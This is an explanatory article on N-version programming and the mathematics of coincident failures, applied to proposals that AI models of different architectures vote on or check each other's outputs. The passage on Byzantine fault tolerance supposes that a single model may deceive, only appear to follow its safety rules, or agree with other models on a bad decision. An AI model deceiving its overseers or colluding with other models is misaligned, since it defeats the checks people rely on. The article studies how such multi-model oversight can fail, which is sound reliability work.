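# N-version programming and whether different AI architectures would fail independently

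## N-version programming and the case for different AI architectures

N-version programming is a method of making software reliable by having several teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all N programs, called versions, on the same input, and a vote among their outputs decides what the system does. If one version makes a mistake, the others outvote it, provided that most versions handle that input correctly. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), introduced the method in 1977 and 1978. Engineers have argued ever since over its premise that separately written programs will fail independently. The same premise now underlies proposals to make AI systems safer by having different models check each other or vote.

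### How the method works

Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traced the idea of N-version programming to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to separate and independent computers, who were then people, and thought the check would be even stronger if they used different methods. In 1837, Babbage wrote of preparing two or more sets of cards that would calculate the same formula in different ways. The UCLA project began in early 1975 under the name "redundant programming".

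A project starts with a specification, which must state completely what the program has to do but leave open how to do it. Every hint about method narrows the range of programs the teams will write, and every ambiguity may lead several teams to the same misreading. The teams then work without contacting each other. In the form of the method that Avizienis set out in 1990, a coordinating team answers the programmers' questions in writing and keeps the correspondence. If two versions later turn out to share a fault, investigators can search the correspondence for the point where the fault leaked from one team to another. Each version must pass an acceptance test before it joins the voting set.

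A supervising program, the N-version executive, runs the versions together and compares their results at agreed places called cross-check points. Two correct programs may differ in the last digits of a number, so the comparison allows a set tolerance. When most versions agree, the executive passes on their result and can use it to repair a version that has made an error. Two versions can reveal a disagreement but not settle it, so when they disagree, a two-version system must shut down safely or use another recovery procedure. At least three versions are needed for a majority to outvote a faulty one.

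The main rival technique in the 1970s was the recovery block, from Brian Randell's group at Newcastle upon Tyne. It runs one program, tests the output with a job-specific check, and runs a second program if the output fails. N-version programming needs no such check, because comparing outputs works the same way for any job. However, as Knight and Leveson (1986) point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, the system assumes that the majority is right when the outputs differ.

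### The conjecture and what independence would buy

Avizienis distinguished a fault, which is a dormant mistake in the code, from a failure, which happens when an input activates the fault and the program stops delivering correct service. The method's founding conjecture was that "the independence of programming efforts will greatly reduce the probability" of the same fault appearing in two or more versions. By 1985 Avizienis had restated it in terms of results, saying that separate effort would make leftover faults unlikely to cause similar errors at the same cross-check point.

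In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that a claim of "low probability" can't be tested without a number. They also pointed out that a vote compares outputs, so what matters is whether versions fail on the same input (a coincident failure). This can happen even when the versions contain quite different mistakes in unrelated parts of their code. Statistical independence of failures could be tested, and some practitioners were already assuming it. Knight and Leveson tested it in their 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program and rejected it.

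Failure independence means that one version's failing on an input says nothing about whether another version fails on it. In symbols, the probability that versions A and B both fail is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Suppose that three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000 (p = 0.001). If their failures are independent, any two versions fail together on 1 input in a million. The majority vote fails when at least two of the three versions fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single version. With five versions, the vote fails only when at least three fail, on about 1 input in 100 million. Few methods of testing or proof could improve reliability that much for the price of two or four more programs of ordinary quality.

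This arithmetic counts the vote as lost whenever two versions fail, even if their wrong outputs differ. If they differ, the voter may find no majority and give no answer. A railway signal can then turn red, but an aircraft's control system has no such option in flight, so a missing answer can be as bad as a wrong one.

The gain shrinks quickly when versions fail together. If, in the same example, 1 percent of each version's failures come from a cause common to all three, that cause affects 1 input in 100,000, and the vote fails on about 13 inputs in a million instead of 3. If the common cause accounts for half of each version's failures, the vote fails on about 500 inputs in a million, half as often as a single version. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reports such losses as redundancy effectiveness, the share of the reliability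 gain expected under independence that voting delivers. It is about one half in the last example. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 how easily small correlations reduce the benefit, using the difficulty function, which gives the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on each input.

Independence helps only where a vote or other check compares the outputs. Without one, variety adds ways to fail. If three independent programs run unsupervised in different places and each fails on 1 input in 1,000, at least one will fail on about 3 inputs in 1,000, whereas three copies of one such program given the same inputs would fail together on 1 in 1,000.

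### Why copies give no protection

Engineers had long protected hardware by running two, three or four identical units side by side. This works because hardware fails for physical reasons, such as wear or electrical disturbances, that rarely affect every unit at once. Software faults, by contrast, are design mistakes, and Avizienis noted that copying a program copies its faults. If an input triggers a fault in one of three copies, all three return the same wrong output, so voting doesn't catch the error. In the example above, three copies would fail on 1,000 inputs in a million, as often as a single copy.

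A language model, an AI system that produces text, usually picks each word partly at random, so copies of the same model can give different answers. A vote among the copies can remove some chance mistakes, but not mistakes the model makes consistently. Giving each copy a different role in its instructions changes less than one might expect. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) reports a test with three copies of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 100 school mathematics questions. The researchers turned each copy's written reasoning into a vector of numbers and compared the vectors. The average similarity was 0.888, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Copies that reason similarly don't necessarily fail together, but they are less likely to notice each other's mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* notes that agreement among AI reviewers built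 on one model may only mean that they are all wrong in the same way.

The remedy in N-version programming was to require the versions to differ. Avizienis listed the things a project could vary:

- the training, experience and location of the programmers
- the algorithms and data structures
- the development methods
- the programming languages
- the tools and working environment
- the methods of testing

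He conjectured that such forced diversity would make shared faults rarer, and that when two versions did share a fault, their wrong outputs would be less likely to match. For AI models, the closest equivalent of a different algorithm is a different architecture.

### Architecture and training recipe

Developers choose a language model's architecture, the structure of the computation that turns an input into an output, and then set its billions of numerical parameters by training rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The training recipe is everything besides the architecture that shapes those parameters: the data, the objective used to score the model's guesses, later fine-tuning on selected examples, and feedback from people or other models.

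- A transformer, the design behind most current language models, handles each word by weighing it directly against the other words it can see, through an operation called attention.
- A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, the experts, and sends each word through only a few of them.
- A state-space model, of which Mamba is the best known, reads text in order and carries forward a compressed running summary in place of looking back at every earlier word.
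- A diffusion language model begins with blanked-out or scrambled text and fills in many positions over several passes, where the other kinds usually write from left to right.

These labels can combine. Most mixture-of-experts models are transformers with one component changed, and *DiffuMamba* (2025) describes a diffusion language model built on a Mamba backbone. Diffusion is also partly an architecture and partly a training recipe, because developers train the model to restore missing text rather than predict the next word. Two models with different labels may therefore differ a lot or very little.

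Commercial models nearly always differ in both architecture and training recipe. To separate the effects, a researcher has to train different architectures in the same way. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) compared a transformer, a Mamba model and a diffusion model on graph planning puzzles, using the same data and optimisation set-up. The Mamba model learned more smoothly than the transformer, which suggested to the researchers that it represented the graph differently internally, and the diffusion model needed fewer examples than either. Architecture alone can therefore change how a model learns a task, but this does not show whether it changes which questions a trained model gets wrong, which is what matters for a vote.

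### The proposal

The proposal is that models of different architectures would catch or outvote each other's errors. John deVadoss of the Global Blockchain Business Council and Matthias Artzt of Deutsche Bank make the fullest case for it in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), which invokes N-version programming by name. They argue that a single model is hard to secure because attackers can get around its refusals with carefully worded prompts, mathematical verification does not scale to large models, and the model may only appear to comply with its safety rules. They therefore assume that any one model can fail or deceive, and look for safety in how several models are combined.

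Their template, Byzantine fault tolerance, comes from distributed computing. It keeps a network of computers correct while some of them send false or contradictory messages. The standard result is that N members can withstand f bad ones if N is at least 3f + 1. Surviving one bad member therefore takes four members, and a decision stands when three of them agree. Two conflicting decisions can't both pass, because any two groups of three drawn from four share at least two members, at least one of those is honest, and an honest member won't back both decisions. The plain three-version vote needs fewer members because it relies on a trusted voter that sees every output, whereas a bad member of a network may send different messages to different peers.

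In the AI setting, the members are models that each receive the same input and propose an answer or an action. The designers isolate the models from one another, so that a faulty one can affect the outcome only through its vote, and map free-form answers to a common set of choices so that the votes can be counted. deVadoss and Artzt warn against relying on identical copies. They recommend different algorithms, architectures, hardware and training data, ideally from several vendors, so that the models "won't all make the same mistakes". A decision tree, a neural network and a set of hand-written rules could all do the same job. deVadoss and Artzt imagine a self-driving car with five decision modules, some relying on cameras and others on radar, that acts only when enough modules agree.

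The guarantee fails if one flaw can make more than f members fail at once. If four models each fail independently on 1 input in 1,000, two or more fail together on about 6 in a million, but a flaw common to all four makes them fail together as often as the flaw is triggered. The paper's example is the Space Shuttle, whose four main flight computers ran identical software, with a fifth running independently written software as a backup against a design bug in the four. The paper also acknowledges that models trained towards the same bad objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision", that four models can require up to four times the computation, and that a majority rule can suppress a real alarm from the one module able to detect a hazard. It is a design argument and contains no experiment on whether models of different architectures fail on different inputs.

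Naam (2026) makes a broader case in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, arguing for many competing AI systems over a few under tight control, and wants developers "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". Hector Zenil and colleagues, whose work is described in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), favour an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals and values that restrain one another. They tested the idea by prompting existing models to adopt different priorities, a diversity of purpose that does not require different architectures.

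Engineers are already building smaller systems on the same reasoning. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applies N-version machine learning, in which different trained models vote on what a road sign is, and the more reliable and confident models get more weight. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes reliability measures for similar systems that locate objects in images. For language models, *Beyond Self-Checking* has models from different families check parts of one another's answers. It reports a correlation of 0.54 between models from different families and 0.77 between models from the same family. This favours using checkers from a different family, though 0.54 is still well above zero.

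Evidence of this kind often reveals less about architecture than its wording suggests. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) found that pairs of models from different families disagreed on 17.5 percent of questions and pairs from the same family on 11.4 percent, and took this to confirm that different families make more independent errors. The paper uses "cross-architecture" for models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, which are both built on transformers. A disagreement rate also doesn't measure independence unless the models' accuracy is known. On yes-or-no questions, two models that each err 10 percent of the time would disagree on 18 percent if their errors were independent. Two that each err 20 percent of the time would disagree on 32 percent, so a rate of 17.5 percent would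 mean they shared many of their errors.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between models' correct answers. It attributes the incomplete overlap to "architectural and training differences" and concludes in favour of architectural diversity, although the comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture and training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefit of varied data, architectures and providers as assumed without much empirical evidence.

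*AI in Government Resilience in an Era of AI Monoculture* names three possible sources of shared errors: a common architecture, overlapping training data drawn from the internet, and tuning methods that developers have converged on. A new architecture removes only the first. If most shared errors come from the data, a state-space or diffusion model trained on the same text could make the same mistakes as the transformer it was meant to check.

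## Why separately made versions can fail together

Two teams that never meet can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. This happens whenever some inputs are harder than others. If most programmers would mishandle a certain case, two separately written programs will often both mishandle it. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this effect mathematically at NASA's Langley Research Center in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They used the model to determine when versions would fail independently and how much less voting improves reliability when they don't.

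### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee considered all the programs that teams could write from one specification by one method. They modeled developing a version as drawing one of these programs at random, with some more likely to be drawn than others. In this model, separate development means that the program one team draws does not affect which program another team draws.

The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a version drawn this way fails on input x. Eckhardt and Lee called it the intensity of coincident errors. A given program either always fails on x or never does, so θ(x) is the share of the population that fails on x, with each program weighted by its probability of being drawn.

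Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) gives a toy example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. Each team produces one of the programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The first three programs all fail on the fourth input, so the probability θ that a team's version fails there is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. All four programs handle the first input, which makes up 99 percent of use, so θ there is 0. Averaged over use, a single version fails 0.58 percent of the time. Two separately made versions both fail 0.37 percent of the time, about 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

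The derivation of the general result starts with one fixed input x, on which each version fails with probability θ(x). Because the teams worked separately, the versions fail independently on that input, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

In service, nobody knows which input will come next. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution that reflects how people use the system. If E stands for the average over that distribution, one version fails with probability E[θ] and two versions fail together with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input, equals E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives:

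P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the prediction under independence. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if θ has the same value on every input that can occur. Versions made by one method therefore fail independently, on average, only if all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. If most inputs give no team trouble and a few cause some teams' versions to fail, the versions cannot fail independently on average.

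They compared two versions of a program to two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If somebody picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the results were independent. The coins don't affect each other and share only the condition, just as two versions share only the input.

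Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the same dependence in terms of evidence. Programming an aircraft to land in severe wind shear is harder than programming it to fly level in calm air. Someone who sees one version of the flight software fail, without knowing the conditions, has reason to think the conditions are difficult, and so to expect the other version to fail as well. The size of this effect follows from dividing the joint probability by E[θ]:

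P(B fails, given that A failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

Hughes reached an equivalent model for hardware in 1987, with stressful operating environments in place of hard inputs. If one of two identical cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for both. Unlike a program, a pump may fail today and start tomorrow under the same conditions. Littlewood extended Hughes's model to allow for this, and the algebra came out the same. A language model that picks its words partly at random can also fail on an input once and succeed the next time, so θ(x) averages over the randomness in its output as well as over the models that training could have produced.

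### A worked example

Suppose that 90 percent of inputs are easy and 10 percent are hard, and that a version fails with probability 0.001 on an easy input and 0.1 on a hard one. One version then fails with probability 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or on 1.09 percent of inputs. Two versions fail together with probability 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010009, or on 0.100 percent. This is about eight times the rate if their failures were independent, which would be 0.0109², or 0.012 percent. Nearly all the joint failures happen on hard inputs. Once one version has failed on an input, the chance that the other fails too rises from 1.09 percent to 9.2 percent.

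On any single input, the formula for a vote among three independent versions still holds, with θ in place of p: the vote fails with probability 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³, or 3θ² − 2θ³. That comes to 0.028 on a hard input and about 0.000003 on an easy one. Averaged over all inputs, the vote fails on 0.28 percent, where independence predicts 0.035 percent. Adding versions widens the gap between the two calculations:

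| Versions voting | Failures with varying difficulty | Failures predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| 3 | 0.28% | 0.035% |
| 5 | 0.086% | 0.0013% |
| 7 | 0.027% | 0.00005% |

Voting among three versions is still worthwhile because it removes about 77 percent of the failures. But an engineer who had assumed that the versions fail independently would see eight times as many failures as planned, and would need seven versions to get the reliability expected from three.

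Eckhardt and Lee's own example had a longer tail. On 98.98 percent of inputs, no version failed. On the rest, θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, ranged from 0.01 to 0.10, with higher values rarer. A single version failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Using five versions cut that rate by a factor of roughly 100, but would have cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if the versions had failed independently. Getting the rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures had been independent.

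Very reliable versions do not necessarily fail independently either. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's cases, θ was 0.05 on 1 input in 100,000 and zero everywhere else, so a single version failed on average once in 2 million inputs. If failures were independent, three such versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives nine failures per billion. The gap depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs, and in this case they all occur within the same small set.

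Developers can therefore reduce joint failures more by working on the hard inputs. In the worked example, removing every failure on the easy 90 percent of inputs would lower each version's failure rate from 1.09 to 1.00 percent but leave joint failures at 0.100 percent. Halving θ on the hard inputs would cut joint failures to 0.025 percent.

Reliability engineers often use a shortcut called the beta-factor, which is the probability that when one component fails, the others have failed from the same cause. Littlewood cites estimates between 0.07 and 0.4 for real equipment and questions whether the factor stays constant as components improve. In the worked example it starts at 0.092, rises to 0.10 if developers fix only the easy inputs, and falls to about 0.04 if they halve the difficulty of the hard ones. A beta-factor measured on one generation of versions may therefore be inaccurate for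 the next.

### Inputs on which voting does harm

Voting corrects errors that a minority makes. If most of the population gets an input wrong, the vote will usually get it wrong too, and more often than a single version would. For three versions, the difference between the vote's failure probability and a single version's is:

3θ² − 2θ³ − θ = θ(2θ − 1)(1 − θ)

A vote among three versions fails less often than a single version when θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is below one half, and more often when θ is above it. At θ = 0.6, a single version fails 60 percent of the time, a vote among three fails 64.8 percent and a vote among five fails 68.3 percent. As the number of versions grows, the vote converges on the answer most of the population would give, so its failure rate approaches 100 percent where θ exceeds one half and zero where θ is lower. Where θ equals one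 half, the vote fails half the time.

The inputs with θ above one half therefore set a minimum failure rate that adding versions cannot reduce. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, this minimum was 5 failures in a million. In another, adding versions helped up to seven and then made the system worse, though it stayed better than a single version. Eckhardt and Lee also proved that voting beats a single version on average if, at every distance from one half, θ is below one half at least as often as it is above. The simplest case is a task on which θ never exceeds one half.

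Eckhardt and Lee thought a task on which voting always hurts was "perhaps highly unlikely" for software. With trained models, it is easy to imagine single inputs on which voting hurts. If a misconception is common in the training text, most models trained on that text may repeat it, and a majority vote among them will then select it.

These quantities are all averages over the versions that could have been built. Two particular versions may fail on completely different inputs, or on many of the same ones. In Knight and Leveson's data, some three-version systems were less reliable than some single versions. Littlewood and colleagues add that nobody can estimate θ(x) for a new software project, since that would take many separately written programs for the same job. They conclude that engineers must measure how much the versions they have built fail together rather than assume it.

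### Two methods instead of one

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all teams draw their programs from the same population, so versions differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, modeled projects that require teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. Each method makes some programs more likely to be written and others less likely, so each has its own difficulty function, θA for method A and θB for method B.

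The derivation follows the same steps. On a fixed input x, a version made by each method both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaged over inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. When the two methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance becomes the variance, which cannot be negative, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

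In the same example, suppose each method has θ = 0.1 on its own hard 10 percent of inputs and 0.001 elsewhere. If the two hard regions coincide, both versions fail on 0.100 percent of inputs, as before. If half of each region lies inside the other, both fail on 0.051 percent. If the regions don't overlap, both fail on 0.0021 percent, less than a fifth of the 0.012 percent expected under independence. The joint rate falls linearly as the overlap shrinks, and it equals the independence figure when a tenth of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other.

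Littlewood and Miller computed these correlations from experimental data and found a positive one in Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one in an experiment where researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They expect positive covariance in practice, but still some gain over a single method.

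If two A versions would fail together as often as two B versions, then an A version and a B version will fail together no more often than two of the same kind. This is because the average of (θA − θB)² can't be negative, so E[θA²] + E[θB²] ≥ 2E[θA θB], where θA and θB are the chances that an A version and a B version fail on a given input. A manager with no reason to prefer either method should therefore use both.

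The guarantee no longer holds when one method is worse than the other. Suppose versions made with method A fail on 10 percent of A's hard inputs, while versions made with method B fail on 15 percent of those inputs and on half the inputs in a region that A handles well. Although the two methods have very different difficulty functions, an A version and a B version fail together on about 0.155 percent of inputs, compared with 0.100 percent for two A versions. Littlewood and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which versions made with two weaker but more different methods fail together less often than two versions made with the best method.

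These results apply most directly to a system that works if any one version is right, such as a reactor protection system in which either of two channels can trigger a shutdown. For such systems, Littlewood and Miller found that, other things being equal, a project should use every available method and spread the versions as evenly as possible among them. With five versions and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

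Majority voting has no such simple rule, and mixing methods can make a vote less reliable. Suppose three classes of input each make up 1 percent of use. Method A's versions always fail on classes 1 and 2, method B's on classes 2 and 3, and method C's on classes 3 and 1. Each version fails on 2 percent of inputs, as does a vote among three versions from one method. A vote among one version from each method fails on 3 percent, because two of the three versions fail on each class. If the system needed only one of those three versions to be correct, it would never fail.

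### What a different architecture would have to change

For AI models, the population is every model that one architecture and training recipe could produce from different random starting values. Two models trained from the same design come from one population, so the variance formula applies. Models with different architectures come from two populations, each with its own difficulty function, so the covariance formula applies instead.

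A new architecture therefore reduces joint failures only to the extent that it changes which inputs are hard. Errors that both models learn from shared training text keep the covariance high. Questions that depend on a detail far back in a long document may lower it, because a state-space model may have lost the detail, while a transformer can look back at the original words. In the worked example, the two architectures would have to share no more than a tenth of their hard inputs to fail together as rarely as independent versions.

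Researchers can measure difficulty functions more easily for model-written code than for human teams' programs, because a language model can write many programs for one specification. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) compares how often human-written and model-written programs fail on each test case. The two sets of failure rates were close on one problem and widely scattered on another. Human-written and model-written programs often failed on different test cases. Pairing a model's program with a human's improved reliability by factors of about 2.3, 8.2 and 15.2 on the three problems.

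The researchers also found that raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, made the model's programs differ more from each other but did not change the gain from adding a human's program. Different AI models, including models with different architectures, shared underlying biases, and the researchers suggest overlapping training text as the likely source. The gains in that experiment came from pairing a model with a human programmer, which is a much larger change than switching architectures.

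Other studies of generated code are consistent with this explanation. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* found that the choice of model affected how much failures coincided more than the programming language did, and that prompting style hardly mattered. Changing a prompt can produce a program that looks different while the same inputs remain hard. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that versions failed together 429 times, when about 115 joint failures would be expected if they failed independently.

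*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies Littlewood and Miller's theory to groups of models and treats different vendor names as weak evidence of independence. Vendors train on overlapping public text, evaluate their models on the same test suites, and sometimes fine-tune models from a common base or distil them (train one model on another's outputs). Shared training data can make the same questions hard for every model. Distillation and common tests create a more direct link, because a specific event in one model's development then affects another's.

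### Testing versions on the same inputs

Projects usually run the same tests on all their versions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) analyzes how this affects joint failures. It assumes that testers notice every failure in a test and completely remove the faults behind it. Testing can then only improve a version, and the only uncertainty is which faults the chosen tests expose.

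Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a randomly drawn version still fails on x after testing with test suite t, and let ζ(x) be its average over all the suites that testers might have drawn. If each version gets its own randomly drawn suite, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)², so they remain independent on any fixed input. If both get the same suite, the probability is:

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

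The variance here is over the choice of test suite T. A suite that misses a type of fault misses it in both versions. The extra term is zero only if every suite would be equally good at exposing failures on x, which Popov and Littlewood consider unrealistic. Averaged over inputs, this term adds to the variance that differences in difficulty already cause.

In the worked example, suppose a test suite has a 50% chance of exposing all the faults behind the hard inputs and otherwise exposes none of them. The easy inputs are unchanged.

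| Testing | One version fails | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09% | 0.100% |
| Each version on its own suite | 0.59% | 0.025% |
| Both versions on the same suite | 0.59% | 0.050% |
| Both versions on both suites | 0.34% | 0.025% |

Testing both versions on the same suite halves their joint failures but makes the versions more alike in how they fail. They now fail together about 14 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, up from eight times before testing. Using a separate suite for each version would have reduced joint failures more for the same number of test runs.

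Cost can reverse that choice. If tests are expensive to write but cheap to run, the project can run both suites on both versions. The pair is then at least as reliable as when each version gets one suite, because any failure that survives both suites in both versions would also have survived one suite in each. In the example, the pair's failure rate is 0.025 percent either way, but each version is more reliable on its own. If running the tests is the main expense, Popov and Littlewood favour a different suite for each version.

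Projects without a reliable way to judge outputs sometimes use back-to-back testing, running the versions on the same inputs and investigating every disagreement. In the worst case, versions that fail together always give the same wrong answer, so testing never reveals a joint failure. Fixing the disagreements then improves each version only on inputs that the other already handled, and the pair is no more reliable than before. If testing continued long enough, the versions would fail on exactly the same inputs.

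Popov and Littlewood suggest that the same analysis covers other things that versions share. When one team finds an ambiguity in the specification and the project sends a clarification to every team, the clarification acts like a test suite run on every version. If it is wrong, all the versions fail on the inputs it affects, which is the extreme case of θ above one half, and no vote can recover from it. A public benchmark can have a similar effect on AI models, because developers who tune different models against the same questions will tend to fix the same weaknesses and leave the same others unfixed.

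When the versions come from different methods, the extra term is a covariance and could be negative. A shared test suite might then be better than separate ones, as well as cheaper. Popov and Littlewood could not say what conditions would make the covariance negative.

### When developments influence each other

Complete isolation is rare in practice. Teams get the same corrections to the specification and hear of the same change of deadline. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the two earlier models to cover any number of such common influences, which they treat as random events that affect both developments. Once the values of all the influences are known, the versions again fail independently on a fixed input. Averaging over what the influences might have been adds a third term:

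P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + average over inputs of Cov(θA given the influences, θB given the influences)

The last covariance measures whether events that make an input harder for one team also make it harder for the other. A shortened deadline probably makes it harder for both. Popov and Littlewood's shared test suite is another common influence, and the variance it adds is a special case of this term.

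Teams can also be alike without any event linking them. Developers who went to similar schools and used the same reference books may have the same blind spots. Salako and Strigini treat this as certain inputs being highly difficult for both teams, which can happen even if the teams are perfectly isolated. Similarly, keeping two AI developers apart has no effect on errors that both models learn from the same public text.

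Whether something counts as a common influence or as part of the difficulty depends on what has already been decided. When two developers use the same training text, its errors are part of the difficulties θA and θB if the text has already been chosen, but the choice of text is a common influence if it has yet to be made. An estimate of joint failures must include the text's effect in only one of these two terms.

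Salako and Strigini looked for changes to a project that are certain not to make matters worse on average. Suppose two teams use the same process and share one random choice, such as a compiler picked for both. If each team instead picks separately at random from the same range, each version is as reliable as before on average, and joint failures can decrease but not increase. Removing a common influence without replacing it carries no such guarantee. For example, dropping common tests would remove a link between the versions but would probably make both worse.

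If the teams use different processes, making a choice separately for each team helps when the choice would affect both in the same direction. If an event that hinders one team helps the other, the link between them is worth keeping. A manager might try to create such a link by letting each team choose its own algorithm, provided the two differ. The rule for choosing between methods also holds whatever influences the developments share: if two versions made by process α fail together as often as two made by process β, one version from each will fail together no more often.

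The analysis complicates the older advice to isolate teams as strictly as possible. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because isolation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. Salako and Strigini reply that a project can choose a degree of isolation between the extremes, and that some communication may improve the versions more than the loss of diversity harms them. But they keep Eckhardt and Lee's warning that when both teams follow the same process, any random influence they share makes joint failure at least as likely as it would be with full isolation, and even full isolation does not make the versions fail independently. The theorems can rank two ways of running a project, but the size of the difference has to come from experiments.

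## Experiments with human programmers

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, ran the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently, and published their results in 1985 and 1986. Earlier projects had raised doubts about independence. At UCLA, for example, John Kelly and Avizienis found 21 related faults in one set of programs. But none of these projects could support a statistical conclusion. In two of them, the researchers accepted an output as correct whenever both versions produced it, which would have hidden any mistake the versions shared. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), researchers have started to produce many versions of one program again now that language models have made them easy to produce.

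### The launch interceptor problem

The program had to decide whether radar echoes came from a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute (RTI) had already used it in a three-version study. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to address ambiguities that RTI's programmers had run into, which made it less likely that a flawed specification would cause shared mistakes.

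Each student wrote a Pascal procedure named DECIDE. Its input is a list of 2 to 100 points on a plane, which stand for the echoes, along with a set of distances, radii, areas and other parameters. It then works through four steps:

1. Test 15 conditions on the points. One condition holds if two consecutive points lie more than a set distance apart. Another holds if three consecutive points don't fit inside a circle of a set radius. A third holds if three consecutive points form an angle that differs from 180 degrees by more than a set margin.
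2. Combine the conditions in pairs. An input table states, for each pair, whether both conditions must hold, whether one is enough, or whether the pair doesn't matter. The results fill a table of 15 rows and 15 columns.
3. Check each row. A row passes if its condition is irrelevant to this launch decision or if every entry in the row is true.
4. Launch only if all 15 rows pass.

Each run produces 241 true-or-false results: the 15 conditions, the 225 table entries and the launch decision.

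### How the students wrote the programs

Nine programs came from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. The programmers were graduate students and final-year undergraduates. Most had worked as programmers for only a few months, though a few had years of experience. On average they spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 hours designing the program and 27 hours debugging and testing it.

Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other but let them use any reference books. Students sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. Each student received 15 sets of inputs with the correct outputs. Each also received a function that compared two numbers to six significant digits, because small rounding differences had looked like failures in RTI's study.

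Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated inputs. Each program got a different set, to avoid filtering the same faults out of all of them. A test of this size mainly removes poor programs. A program that fails on 1 input in 100 has a 13 percent chance of passing, and one that fails on 1 in 1,000 has an 82 percent chance.

Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson used 15 computers to run all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They compared every result with that of a reference program, the gold version. RTI had run the original gold version on several million inputs, and the Virginia group reviewed it again after translating it into Pascal. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference. This method could not detect a mistake shared by the gold version and all 27 programs, but such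 a mistake would have been further evidence against independence.

### Results

Twenty-three of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst was right on 99.03 percent and accounted for about half of the 18,962 failures recorded across all the programs. Twenty-one students had estimated their own programs' reliability at between 0.75 and 1, and most of the programs did better than the students expected.

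On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. The gap is far wider for larger groups of programs:

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | 0.001 |

Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. If programs this reliable failed independently, even four would almost never fail on the same input, so the tenfold excess in the total understates how strongly the failures clustered.

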